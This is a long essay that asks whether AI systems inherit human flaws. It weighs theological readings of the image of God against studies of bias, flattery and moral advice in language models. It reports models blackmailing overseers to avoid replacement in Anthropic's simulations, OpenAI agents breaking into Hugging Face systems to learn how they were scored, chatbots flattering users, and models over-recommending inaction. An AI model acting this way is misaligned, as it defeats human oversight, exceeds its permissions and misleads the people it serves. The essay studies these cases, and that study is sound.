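This version of the idea allows some predictions. Suppose a husband and wife separately describe the same quarrel to a chatbot, and it sides with each of them. They then describe the quarrel in one conversation that both can read. If the flattery depends on the relationship, the chatbot should become more even-handed, because it can no longer please one of them without annoying the other. Over several releases, a company that charges a flat fee should also produce a less clingy companion than one that earns money by the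 minute. If the flattery stayed the same whoever was present and however the company earned its money, there would be little reason to explain it by relationships.

### Protecting human relationships

Improving a machine's reasoning reduces its errors, but a chatbot that becomes a better companion may do more harm. If the widower's chatbot remembered his stories and teased him about his football team, he would have even less reason to ring his daughter. The remedy therefore has to protect his relationships with people, which improving the chatbot may not do.

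Herzfeld advises most people not to use AI, according to The UpWords Podcast. She accepts narrow tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and which people are unlikely to mistake for a friend. Her 2023 book closes with guidelines based on the Rule of Saint Benedict, a sixth-century guide for monks. One of them is that technology must always serve love of neighbour.

Makers who keep selling companion programs can at least stop them from claiming to miss people. They can let the program disagree with the widower, end a long session, and suggest that he ring his daughter. Their designers can spend time with people who stammer before releasing a voice. Churches and health services can continue to reserve visiting and counselling for human beings, even when a program would be cheaper.

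Giving up chatbots is easiest for people who have friends. If the widower's daughter lives abroad and he knows nobody in his street, following Herzfeld's advice would leave him with no conversation at home, so somebody has to visit him. On Barth's account, the visitor should also ask him for something, such as help with a broken gate.

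## Whether AI is an image of humanity at all

The substantive, functional and relational readings differ on what the likeness consists of, but anyone who applies them to AI assumes that a likeness exists. Some writers reject the word "image" for AI, or think a powerful machine would be nothing like a human being. Others think the likeness is closer than Herzfeld claimed in 2002.

A 2023 court case is an example of what these descriptions need to explain. Two New York lawyers submitted a brief for a man who said he had been injured on a flight, and it cited earlier court decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers had got them from ChatGPT, and when he asked it whether one of the cases was real, it answered that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Neither the lawyers nor OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had wanted invented cases.

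### A figure of the human

Jiménez-Rodríguez calls AI a *figura hominis*, a figure of the human. He takes the idea from the Spanish philosopher Xavier Zubiri, who held that a figure is the appearance of something else and gets its structure from that thing. On this account, AI's abilities come from the people who design it, choose its data and decide how it learns. It resembles them in some respects and could not exist without them.

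He avoids "image" partly because Christians have reserved it for human beings in relation to God, and above all for Christ. The Hebrew Bible uses its word for "image", *tselem*, more broadly, including for Seth's resemblance to Adam and for idols. He adds that only God can create in his own image, because God is perfect and gives creatures a limited share in what he has. This explains why God's images are special, but it doesn't show that imperfect makers cannot produce lesser ones. Aquinas, following Augustine, said that a king has one kind of image in his son and another on a silver coin.

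His argument about language is better. Engineers describe machines with words borrowed from human life, and he thinks the words lose much of their meaning on the way. He compares seven such concepts, including these three:

| Concept | In a human being | In a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Attraction to truth and wisdom | Processing information to solve problems |
| Freedom and agency | The capacity to choose, act and change things | Optimising a set function and acting on the result |
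| Relationship | Friendship and love | Exchanges that solve problems, extract information and make predictions |

Theologians also borrow a human word when they call God wise, but they mean that God has wisdom in its perfect form. When such words are applied to machines, according to Jiménez-Rodríguez, they mean less than they do for people. A satnav, for example, decides on a route by finding the fastest one. A woman deciding whether to leave her job and nurse her father has to establish the facts, work out what matters to her and consider what she owes him.

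Jiménez-Rodríguez does not discuss inherited faults, but if he is right that programs have agency only in a reduced sense, then words for faults also apply to them only in a reduced sense. A lying witness, for example, knows the truth and wants the court to believe something else, and a program with reduced agency cannot be dishonest in that full sense. This argument counts against McKenzie's talk of sin infecting machines, but the false cases in the brief still need to be explained.

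### Causal likeness and a medieval rule

Jiménez-Rodríguez explains why AI resembles people by drawing on the theologian Andrew Davison, who wrote in 2021 about an "analogy of causal similitude", the idea that agents give something of what they are to what they make. Medieval writers used the example of fire, which heats other things because it is hot itself. People can solve problems and hold conversations, and they have given machines reduced versions of these abilities.

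Faults can pass to machines even if makers can give only what they have. Augustine and Aquinas held that evil is the lack of a good that ought to be there, as blindness is a lack of sight, and it might seem that makers cannot give a lack. But a copy can lack what its original lacks. A monk who copies a manuscript with a missing page will produce another manuscript without that page, however careful he is. A model trained on medical books that omit women's symptoms would likewise have little information about them. Many human faults also depend on real abilities. A flatterer has to be good at guessing what people want to hear, and a machine can get that skill from people as easily as any other.

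Jiménez-Rodríguez sums up his view by adapting a rule of the Fourth Lateran Council to human beings and AI. The rule is that any similarity between the Creator and a creature implies a greater dissimilarity. The council set it out in 1215 when it condemned a work by Joachim of Fiore, an Italian abbot who had compared the unity of the Trinity to the unity of many believers in one church.

The original rule has a firm basis in the Christian belief that God is infinite and creatures are not. People and machines are both finite, so anyone who claims that they are more unlike than alike needs some way to measure it. Even if the adapted rule is true, it doesn't identify which features differ. A machine could be mostly unlike people and still share particular traits with them, as a parrot can pick up its owner's words.

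A machine can therefore inherit its makers' faults even if we reject the word "image". Jiménez-Rodríguez's own account helps explain how, since he says that a machine's abilities come from the people who design it, choose its data and set up its training. Faults can come the same way. He has a good case against calling the machine a sinner, but the argument for inherited flaws doesn't require it to be one.

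### A tool and its users

A simpler way to deny the likeness is to call AI a tool. The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops that ended in 1965, described technology as a means by which people extend their mastery over nature. *Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age* (Amo Usanos and Farrugia, 2026) points out that this makes technology an object outside human beings and at their disposal. A saw does not take on its owner's character, and the owner is at fault if he uses it to cut down his neighbour's tree.

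Dorobantu (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions*, says much the same about social media. Its programs track what excites or enrages people and show them more of it. He compares these programs to the demons of traditional theology, who study each person to find the right temptation. But the programs have no evil intention, and he warns that even verbs such as "want" and "learn" are metaphors when applied to programs. He sees the harm as a side effect of corporate greed, and the real evil as "humans exploiting other humans".

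On this view the lawyers were at fault for not looking up the cases, and perhaps OpenAI was at fault for offering a program that invented them. This is right about responsibility, and it stops a company from blaming its software, but it doesn't explain why the program produced false cases when it could have produced none. Aquinas knew that a tool can spoil the work. A small child, he says, may walk badly because he is weak, but a lame man walks badly because of his leg, which is his instrument. An honest carpenter with a faulty ruler will cut every shelf too short. He may be responsible for checking the ruler, but that doesn't explain how it came to be faulty.

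Jiménez-Rodríguez rejects the tool view for another reason, that AI does things other tools don't. It proposes options, acts on its surroundings, produces unexpected results and can help improve its own algorithms. He cites Pope Francis, who told the G7 leaders in 2024 that AI is a tool of its own kind because it can adapt to its task and make choices independently of the person using it.

Karl Barth thought no technology was neutral. According to Amo Usanos and Farrugia, he counted technology among the "masterless powers", which become almost independent of people and impose themselves on them. For example, once a town has closed its railway and moved its shops to the ring road, everybody needs a car, including people who voted against the plan. If Barth is right, human sin can cause a fault for which no single maker or user is responsible. The tool view has trouble with such faults because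 it assigns responsibility to particular people.

### A mirror

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, gives a secular account in her 2024 book *The AI Mirror*. She argues that a language model reflects human thinking without being another thinker, just as a mirror shows a face without a second person behind the glass. The model reflects the past because developers can train it only on what people have already written and done. She worries that people who let such systems guide their decisions will repeat that past.

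Vallor's account gives more direct support than Jiménez-Rodríguez's to the idea that AI inherits human flaws, and it doesn't need the doctrine of the Fall. She calls AI a mirror, so if people have written about the poor with contempt, AI will reproduce that contempt. It will also distort, because some groups wrote far more than others, and it will overrepresent some people and leave others out. The contempt is still human, since the machine has no opinion of the poor. Driscoll, who also calls AI a mirror, could accept nearly all of this.

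The mirror metaphor suits pretraining better than the later stages. Training on human feedback adjusts a model towards answers that people like, whereas a mirror does not change to please the person looking into it. Some programs hardly reflect people at all. *A for Artificial, but Also Alien* (Dorobantu, 2024) mentions programs that learn chess or Go by playing countless games against themselves. People supply the rules and the aim of winning, but the program has no human games to learn from, so any strange weakness it has did not come from copying human players.

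The false court cases fit the metaphor only in part. They closely reflected the way lawyers write citations, but not the law itself, because the cases were not in the law reports.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine could ever have a mind. Dorobantu takes no side, but he notes that nobody has a good theory of why people or animals are conscious, and he is inclined to put the burden of proof on those who say AI could never be conscious. Vallor's account of faults would still hold even if AI could be conscious, since a conscious machine could learn contempt from the same books.

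### A mind unlike a human one

Dorobantu argues in *Human-Level, but Non-Humanlike* (2022) that a machine could reach human-level intelligence and still be very unlike a human being. If so, its failures might also be unlike human failures. Jiménez-Rodríguez lists Dorobantu among the theologians who regard AI as a tool, but this is only partly right, since Dorobantu is also interested in machines that might be much more than tools.

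Dorobantu says that current AI is humanlike in what it produces but not in how it works. A person can learn to recognise a new kind of object from a handful of pictures, sometimes from one, while an image program may need hundreds of thousands. Recent models can now often do this from a few examples too, but only after enormous training on other material. In his better example, researchers found that small changes to a stop sign, such as a few stickers, could make an advanced program classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A tired driver might miss a stop sign, but a few stickers would not make him read it as a speed limit.

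Language models have also had faults unlike human ones. Early chatbots often miscounted the letters in a short word that they could spell correctly. A model receives text in chunks that may be whole words, rather than letter by letter as a child does.

In *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Dorobantu writes that a machine's mistakes are not of a kind "that any human would make". This is too sweeping, since a program that turns down a loan because of the applicant's foreign surname is making a mistake that people make too. Dorobantu accepts this in his article on theological questions, where he says that programs already inherit the biases of their programmers and their data. He adds that if sin affects the whole of creation, AI will reflect its creators' moral failings without becoming evil itself. The two claims are compatible if some machine errors are unlike ours because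 of how machines perceive and learn, while others resemble ours because of what people gave them to learn from.

Most of Dorobantu's 2024 article concerns a hypothetical conscious machine. It might detect a person's heartbeat from disturbances in a Wi-Fi signal, remember everything that had happened to it and inspect all its own workings. It might think so quickly that watching people would be like watching a garden grow. Evolution would not have shaped it to look for food or a mate, so Dorobantu thinks it is very unlikely to share human needs.

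He then imagines the virtues of such a machine, several of which carry dangers. It might be so patient that it did nothing in an emergency. Its curiosity might turn into obsessions with no practical or moral point. It might trace causes and effects at such length that it became reluctant to act. A man who watches a house burn without calling the fire brigade is probably frightened or callous, but this machine might fail to call because it was still considering what to do.

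Dorobantu stresses that he is speculating. He also noticed that most of the virtues on his list, such as unlimited compassion and patience, are ones that Jews and Christians attribute to God, which weakens the argument. He explains this by saying that people usually imagine God with human characteristics but without human limits. He may have imagined his machine in the same way, which would make it less alien than he intended.

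Dorobantu's *Cognitive Vulnerability, Artificial Intelligence, and the Image of God in Humans* treats people's cognitive biases as part of what produces their particular kind of intelligence. A machine that works very differently should be less likely to develop the same biases by itself, so if it shows them, it may well have inherited them from people. This is an inference from Dorobantu's view, and it would fail if the machine had similar limits of its own, such as too little time to consider every option.

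AI faults that are foreign to humans would not be safer than faults inherited from them. People know what greed looks like because they have seen it in themselves, so they can check a machine for it before they use it. They would probably recognise a foreign fault once it appeared, because no human shares it, but they might not think to look for it until it had caused a failure, such as a self-driving car going through a junction without stopping.

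### A new member of the family

Herzfeld once moved in the opposite direction. According to Jiménez-Rodríguez, her 2007 article "A New Member of the Family?" proposed widening the image of God to include other members of the "cognitive family", AI among them. The reasoning is that people bear God's image and so share something of what God is, and when they make AI in their own image, they pass some human qualities on to it. In her 2023 book she is much more doubtful about machines as partners, so she may no longer hold this view.

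If good qualities can pass from God through people to machines, it is hard to see why human flaws would not pass to machines too. Herzfeld's proposal therefore supports the idea of inherited flaws at least as well as McKenzie's argument does, and it includes the inherited strengths that he left out. The word "family" also brings back the comparison with a child that McKenzie gave up, but Herzfeld would still need to show how each quality reaches the machine.

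Ryan Haecker, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, argued that machines may be made in the image of God. Anne Foerst, the theologian who wrote about the robot Cog, based the image on God's command to look after the earth rather than on anything special in human nature. In Dorobantu's account of her view, an intelligent enough robot could choose to obey that command and so act as God's image.

The theologian Braden Molhoek, writing in 2022, started from the idea that God created people to be co-creators who help continue his work. According to Jiménez-Rodríguez, Molhoek argued that an AI with general intelligence would be in God's image because it could create things. Molhoek also suggested that machines always connected and sharing information could develop deeper communities.

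Jiménez-Rodríguez replies that surprising results are not enough for creativity, since a creator also needs a purpose and the freedom to pursue it, often for the sake of values such as beauty and truth. He adds that the Bible contains no case of God calling a non-human intelligence to be his image. The second reply is weaker than the first. The biblical writers had no thinking machines to write about, and Aquinas counted angels as images of God because they have intellects, without requiring a special call.

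If Molhoek is right, a machine could have faults that it neither inherited nor acquired by accident. A co-creator that can choose freely can choose badly, and the fault is then its own. Christians have usually said this about Adam, whose nature was undamaged when he first sinned. So a free machine might go wrong even if saints had built it and trained it only on the truth. It would resemble people in being free, without having copied their sins. Molhoek's connected machines might also share a bad choice as quickly as a good one. These too are inferences from his view.

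### Resemblance or difference

These writers disagree about whether a machine goes wrong because it is like people or because it is unlike them. Vallor's mirror and Herzfeld's family suggest that the likeness is the cause, while Dorobantu's road sign suggests that the difference is. Each cause calls for a different remedy. If a model shows contempt for the poor because its sources do, developers should make it less like those sources. If a car misreads a sign because it relies on the wrong details, they should make it recognize signs more as a human driver does.

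The invented court cases seem to need both explanations. ChatGPT's citations were convincing enough to fool people because it had learned from lawyers what a citation looks like, with the parties, the court and the year in the right order. But an honest lawyer who cites a case has usually looked it up and remembers doing so. ChatGPT could produce a citation without such a memory and had none to check. If it had worked more as lawyers do, it might have detected that it had never read the cases.

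A machine may share a fault with people without having inherited it from them. Fog obscures the view of both drivers and cameras, for example, but cameras didn't get this problem from drivers. To show that a machine got a fault from people, experimenters need retraining tests like those for the hiring model.

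## Which human flaws have been measured in AI systems

Researchers have tested language models for several of the faults we would expect from the three readings, although few did so with theology in mind. The table lists the main expectations, all of which are inferences from the theologians' premises. The relationship with God has its own row because Barth put it first and it needs a different kind of test.

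| Reading | Expected flaw | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason and will | The mistakes and excuses people make when they judge right and wrong | Sound judgement where most people go wrong, or mistakes that people don't make |
| Ruling | Taking power from the owners, or exploiting people on the owners' behalf | Giving up control when told to, and refusing to exploit people |
| Relationship with other people | Flattering the user, and contempt for outsiders | The same honesty and respect for everyone |
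| Relationship with God | Leaving God out, or putting something else in his place | Advice that takes God into account without a request to do so |

The most useful experiments test people and AI systems on the same questions, because a flaw is a human one only if people have it too. Some well-known studies did not do this. The published experiments used models released before 2026, and companies have since released more capable ones.

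### Doing nothing and answering no

Many people feel worse about harm they cause by acting than about equal harm they allow by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. For example, a nurse who finds out that a colleague has been falsifying records may feel worse about getting him fired by reporting him than about putting a patient at risk by keeping quiet. If a machine has copied human moral reasoning, it should have this bias too.

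*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1-Instruct. People and models considered the same 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted suicide and reporting wrongdoing. The other nine set a person's own interests against a group's, as when a household decides whether to save water in a drought.

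In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would have helped more people, and whether or not it meant breaking a moral rule. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, gives the example of asking models whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health. They tended to recommend leaving the law unchanged.

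The models also had a bias towards answering "no", which differs from omission bias. Suppose a model is asked whether the nurse should report him, and then whether she should keep quiet. A model that prefers inaction will answer no to the first question and yes to the second, while one that tends to say no will answer no to both, so its advice depends on how the question is worded. The researchers reworded their dilemmas to check for this in a study with 474 new participants. The models showed both biases, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. A further study, with 491 people, used everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models showed both biases and people showed neither.

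These results only partly support the idea that machines inherit human faults. Omission bias is a well-known human flaw, and the models showed a stronger form of it. But the people who judged the everyday quarrels did not show it, so on those questions the models' bias did not exaggerate one found in the comparison group. The bias towards "no" did not appear in people, and it resembles Dorobantu's misread stop sign more than anything in Augustine.

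The models were also less selfish than people. In the problems about group interests, they more often recommended giving money away or helping a competitor. A Reformed theologian who expects corrupted reason to make excuses for self-interest has to explain this. Augustine's account fits a little better, since a machine that owns nothing has no reason to argue for keeping things, but it doesn't explain why the same machine would be so reluctant to act. The result is also weaker than it looks, because the study measured recommendations and the models had no money of their own to give. A model that recommends sharing water might not share it if it controlled the supply.

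Omission bias fits the functional reading as well as it fits the substantive one. In the parable of the talents (Matthew 25:14–30), a servant is so afraid of losing his master's money that he buries it, and the master condemns him for doing nothing with it. A machine that always advises people to leave things alone would fail as a deputy in the same way. Poor reasoning about harm and poor service lead to the same answers, so the experiment cannot distinguish them.

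Other research gives reasons to be careful with tests like these. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgements could change when the researchers relabelled two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements do not hold. Cheung and colleagues' main result is probably still sound, because Oh and Demberg were criticising older work and the same biases appeared with several models, kinds of dilemma and ways of asking. But a person who has decided to report her colleague doesn't change her mind because the options are relabelled, so it may be wrong to think of a model as having moral views at all.

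Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that lacking a human bias does not by itself make a model a good judge. A program that picked its answers at random would have no omission bias, but its advice would be useless.

### Us and them

People favour their own group even when the group hardly matters. Psychologists have found that volunteers discriminate between admirers of the painter Klee and admirers of Kandinsky. On the relational reading, a machine made in the image of such people should speak well of "us" and badly of "them".

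Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested 77 models for these biases. They had each model write 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". One model continued "We are" with "a group of talented young people", and another continued "They are" with an obscene insult. A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

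Fifty-six of the models could be tested with only the opening words "We are" or "They are". Across these models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115 per cent higher after "They are". In sentences with the same openings from four large collections of web text, most of it written by people, the figures were 68 and 70 per cent.

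Because these figures are odds, the gap between models and people is smaller than it sounds. If 25 in every 100 "They are" sentences were positive, the models' figure would mean about 39 positive "We are" sentences in every 100, and the human figure about 36. Of the 56 models, 44 were individually statistically indistinguishable from the human average in how much they favoured "us", and 42 in how hostile they were to "them". Four models showed no clear favouritism, and six showed no clear hostility.

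The flaw was generally weaker in models that developers had adjusted to follow instructions or suit people's preferences, as they do with commercial chatbots, and the researchers could not detect it in several of these models. Making a model larger did not weaken the flaw, and hostility rose very slightly with size.

In the preprint of the study, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) give figures for real conversations from two public collections, which together hold about one and a half million. In the collection of conversations with ChatGPT, the odds of a negative sentence were 40 per cent higher after "They are" when ChatGPT was writing, and 120 per cent higher when its users were. In the other collection, which covers 25 models, the odds were 78 per cent higher for the models and 208 per cent higher for the users. Users were therefore more hostile to "them" than the models were in both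 collections. ChatGPT's users were also more positive about "us" than ChatGPT was, but in the other collection the models were more positive about "us" than the users.

The method is crude, since "they" might refer to objects such as shoes rather than people. The same problem affects the human sentences, so the comparison is reasonably fair. What the result means for a language model is less clear, because a model doesn't belong to any group. When it writes "We are", it may be continuing a company's apology or a football club's website. The sentences sound loyal or contemptuous, but nobody holds those attitudes. Barth's followers could accept this, since they care about how the contempt affects readers.

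Niebuhr would also have had an explanation. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) he argued that groups are more selfish than the individuals in them, and he later treated the pride of nations as one of the main forms of sin. His account of the image belongs to the substantive reading, but it leads to the same expectation about "us" and "them" as the relational reading, so counting positive sentences cannot show which reading is right.

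### Prejudices that direct questions miss

A man can sincerely say that women are as good at science as men and still think of a man whenever somebody mentions a physicist. Psychologists try to detect such associations with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing one of two keys. Most people are quicker when the words that share a key match a stereotype, such as "science" and male names.

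Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted the idea for language models. They gave a model two names or group words, such as "girl" and "boy", and a list of other words, and asked it to write one of the two after each word on the list. The bias score is the share of words given to "girl" that were stereotypically female, plus the share of words given to "boy" that were stereotypically male, minus 1. A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, 0 means no bias, and −1 means it reversed the stereotype every time.

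OpenAI's GPT-4 once divided 14 school subjects equally between the words "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven it gave to "girl" were arts subjects, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were sciences or mathematics, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. When the groups were "white" and "black", GPT-4 put all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", for a score of 1.

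Bai and colleagues tested eight models with 33,600 prompts and found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. They found no bias for Asian and Hispanic names. For sexual orientation, the models reversed the usual prejudice by associating gay people with good things. Larger models tended to have stronger biases than small ones. Direct questions would not have revealed these biases. For example, when a question didn't give enough information to say which person was at fault, GPT-4 correctly replied 98 per cent of the time that it couldn't tell.

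The strongest racial results need careful interpretation. English speakers have long described moods and deeds as black, so a model might link "black" with "tragic" without any reference to people. Tests that used African names instead of the colour are better evidence of racial prejudice, and they found a smaller bias.

The researchers also checked whether the associations affected decisions. In one test, a model wrote short profiles of a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and then chose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Julia the wedding workshop. It was also more likely to recommend a black candidate for a secretary job and a white candidate for an executive job. The models refused to decide in about a fifth of the tests, and their decisions were less biased than their associations. But more biased associations went with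 more biased decisions. When GPT-4 did both tasks in a row, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high at the maximum association score as at a neutral one.

GPT-4 was more biased when it had to choose between a woman and a man than when it considered one person at a time. When asked about a female student alone, it said she should study science in 91 per cent of cases and the humanities in 100 per cent. The hiring model's slight preference for men similarly became extreme once the company ranked applicants. GPT-4 was also poor at finding these biases when the researchers asked it to check its own answers, a difficulty many people have with their own prejudices.

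*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a follow-up by Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), applied the method to medicine with 24 sets of words and ten models, including GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each model answered 1,200 prompts for each task. In one task, it wrote profiles of a white patient and a black patient, then decided which was more likely to follow medical advice and which to resist it. All ten models were biased. The average association scores were highest for race, at 0.61, and for social and economic status, at 0.56. Stronger associations again went with more discriminatory decisions. The researchers collected the answers between May and July 2025, so the study supports the earlier finding but does not show whether the newest models have the same bias.

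One of the DeepSeek models works through a problem in writing before it answers. Jia and colleagues found that this extra reasoning did not significantly reduce prejudice, as it should have if prejudice were only hasty judgement. The result is some evidence for the Reformed view that reasoning can justify a prejudice as easily as correct it. To show that the model's reasoning was justifying a prejudice, researchers would have to examine what it wrote before answering, since the score would be the same if the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

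Neither study gave the same test to people. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with human ones, because the human test measures speed and theirs counts words. They also write that GPT-4's association of "black" with bad things is more extreme than people's, which is hard to reconcile with the warning. The studies show that models have the same kinds of prejudice as people, but they can't establish whether models are more or less prejudiced.

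The relational and substantive readings explain these results equally well. A model that calls a black patient resistant is treating him with contempt, and it is also reasoning badly from his skin colour to his behaviour. A test with objects might separate the two readings. Researchers could ask a model to compare two makes of car that have different reputations but repair records showing equal reliability. If the reputations still decided its answers, the model would have a general problem with evidence. If it judged cars fairly and patients unfairly, the relational reading would explain the results better.

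### Flattery

On the relational reading, flattery is the most obvious fault to expect in a chatbot. In work published from 2025 onwards, the computer scientist Myra Cheng and her colleagues tested for it by comparing how chatbots and people responded to users who described their own conduct. The chatbots approved much more often, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. They also often sided with whichever party to a quarrel was asking, as the relational reading predicts for the husband and wife who describe their quarrel separately.

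Cheng's team then found that volunteers who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Of the results so far, this one best supports the relational reading, because the harm falls on someone outside the conversation, such as a sister who might otherwise have received an apology.

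But if Augustine is right, we should also expect a model to judge strangers more soundly than it judges its users. On his account, the user's desire distorts the model's judgement, while on Barth's, the fault is in how the user and the model deal with each other. It is hard to think of a real case in which only one of these would be true.

The comparison with people also depends on which people one chooses. Cheng's team drew partly on judgements from an online forum, where strangers can be blunt because they have no friendship to protect. Chatbots may flatter people more than strangers do but no more than close friends do. It would be useful to know whether people think of chatbots as strangers or as friends.

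Hu and colleagues suggest that the favouritism towards "us" remaining in chatbots could also be linked to flattery. If a user writes proudly about his town, a model that flatters him will praise the town too, and that praise will count as loyalty to a group.

### Taking power

The functional reading leads us to expect that machines will turn on the people they work for. This expectation is the most alarming and has the least experimental evidence. The best-known test is a set of simulations Anthropic published in 2025, in which models from several companies worked as assistants in imaginary firms. When they received information that the firm planned to replace them, some models acted against the people in charge, in some cases through blackmail.

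No human employees took the same test. People sometimes use dishonest means to keep a job, but few blackmail their boss when they learn they are about to lose it. Anthropic also designed the scenarios so that the models had few harmless ways to avoid replacement, and at the time it reported no such behaviour in ordinary use. The simulations show that models can act this way when they have few other options, but they give little idea of how often it would happen in a real office.

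They also don't show that the models wanted power for its own sake, since avoiding replacement helps with almost any task. The behaviour also fits Niebuhr's account of sin. If a model really had the anxious freedom he described, blackmailing someone to avoid replacement would be close to a clear example.

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and judged in an August report that the agents' main motive was to understand how they were scored.

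The functional reading is right to draw attention to this serious breach of limits, since a deputy who breaks into other people's property exceeds his authority. But on METR's account, the agents behaved rather like a pupil who breaks into the school office to find out how the teacher marks essays. People do this too, so the fault is recognisably human, though it has more to do with pleasing an examiner than with ruling.

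Neither the simulations nor the incident is equivalent to the irrigation owners' test with useless gates, and neither covers the obedient program with greedy owners, which is probably the more common danger.

### Leaving God out

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a theological experiment. Its main authors work for Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. They put 807 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, money and faith to 20 models available in December 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. Some questions had a correct answer, but more than half asked for advice or judgement.

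Other language models scored the answers out of 100. One set of scores was based on a general account of human flourishing that people of many beliefs could accept. For the other set, each judge took the role of a Christian expert and used criteria based on beliefs that Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant churches share. The questions and scoring method stayed the same. The overall score was a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. For example, a model with 90 for health and 40 for faith would get 60 for those two, instead of the 65 an ordinary average would give.

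Every model scored lower by the Christian criteria. The average fell from 78 to 61, and individual models lost between 10 and 22 points. Scores fell most for faith, from 79 to 48, and least for health, from 80 to 75. Scores for relationships fell from 84 to 73. The models still did well on questions of fact, so the decline came from the kind of advice they gave.

One question came from someone badly hurt by a close friend. A typical model response described forgiveness as "a powerful tool for your own healing" and suggested keeping a journal or seeing a therapist. A response that scored higher by the Christian criteria cited the command in Ephesians to forgive as God has forgiven, and recommended prayer and perhaps talking to a pastor. The researchers call the typical pattern procedural secularism, meaning that the models avoid taking a position on God, put the individual's choices and well-being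 first, and use the language of therapy.

The typical answer also recommends forgiveness because it benefits the person who forgives, which is close to what Luther meant by a self curved in on itself. Nobody designed the benchmark to test his idea, but it would be worth counting how often models give a selfish reason for doing something good.

The lower scores do not by themselves show a fault in the models, because under the Christian criteria an answer that leaves God out loses marks whether or not it is good advice. The researchers say that the scores measure agreement with a chosen standard, not correctness, and that other traditions could build their own benchmarks. A Muslim benchmark would presumably give a lower score to the answer that quoted Ephesians, and an atheist might prefer the answer that mentioned the journal.

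Even on Christian terms, leaving God out of an answer doesn't always mean turning away from him. The person with the unkind friend did not mention any religion. A Christian doctor might give a stranger much the same advice as the typical model, and pray for her afterwards. The models can also write in a Christian way when a user asks, so the omission isn't due to a lack of knowledge. The researchers have not yet measured how much the scores would rise if they told the models to answer as Christians.

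Another weakness is the use of language models as judges, since models that are poor at Christian reasoning may also be poor at grading it. The researchers compared GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as judges, and the two ranked the models in much the same order. But both come from the same company and may make the same mistakes. The researchers plan to involve theologians and pastors in later versions.

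The benchmark also provides little evidence about idolatry, because idolatry would develop over months of use and each test consisted of a single question and answer. In the researchers' examples, the typical model recommends therapists and journals and never suggests relying on the chatbot instead.

The researchers would need to put the same questions to people to find out whether the models share a human habit of leaving God out. They could ask churchgoers, pastors and people with no religion how they would advise the person with the unkind friend, and have theologians mark the answers without knowing who or what wrote them. If the churchgoers also talked mostly about healing and therapists, the models would be reflecting the way many Christians already give advice. But if the churchgoers brought up prayer much more often than the models did, the models would be leaving out something that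 many of the people they are supposed to resemble still say.

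## Whether those flaws are copied from people or arise in training

A chatbot may recommend a therapist and leave out prayer, as a churchgoer might, without having learned this from churchgoers. To find out where a fault came from, researchers need retraining tests like those for the hiring model. Few have run such tests, because training a model several times is expensive, and most of the tests used models much smaller than the ones companies sell.

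### Stories about wicked machines

People have written a great deal about machines that lie, seize power and refuse to let anyone switch them off. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on this material makes a model behave worse. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters each. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including stories about characters such as HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, about AI systems in difficult situations. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

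Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of imagined situations. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers call the secret loyalty misaligned, meaning that it goes against what people intended. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether the documents also affected the models' choices in situations they didn't cover.

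| What the model learned from | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would make the misaligned choice half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent are both close to chance. The documents about badly behaved AI also made no difference to the other questions. The filtered model is better evidence that writing about AI does harm, since it chose wrongly much less often on both sets. But the good examples had by far the largest effect.

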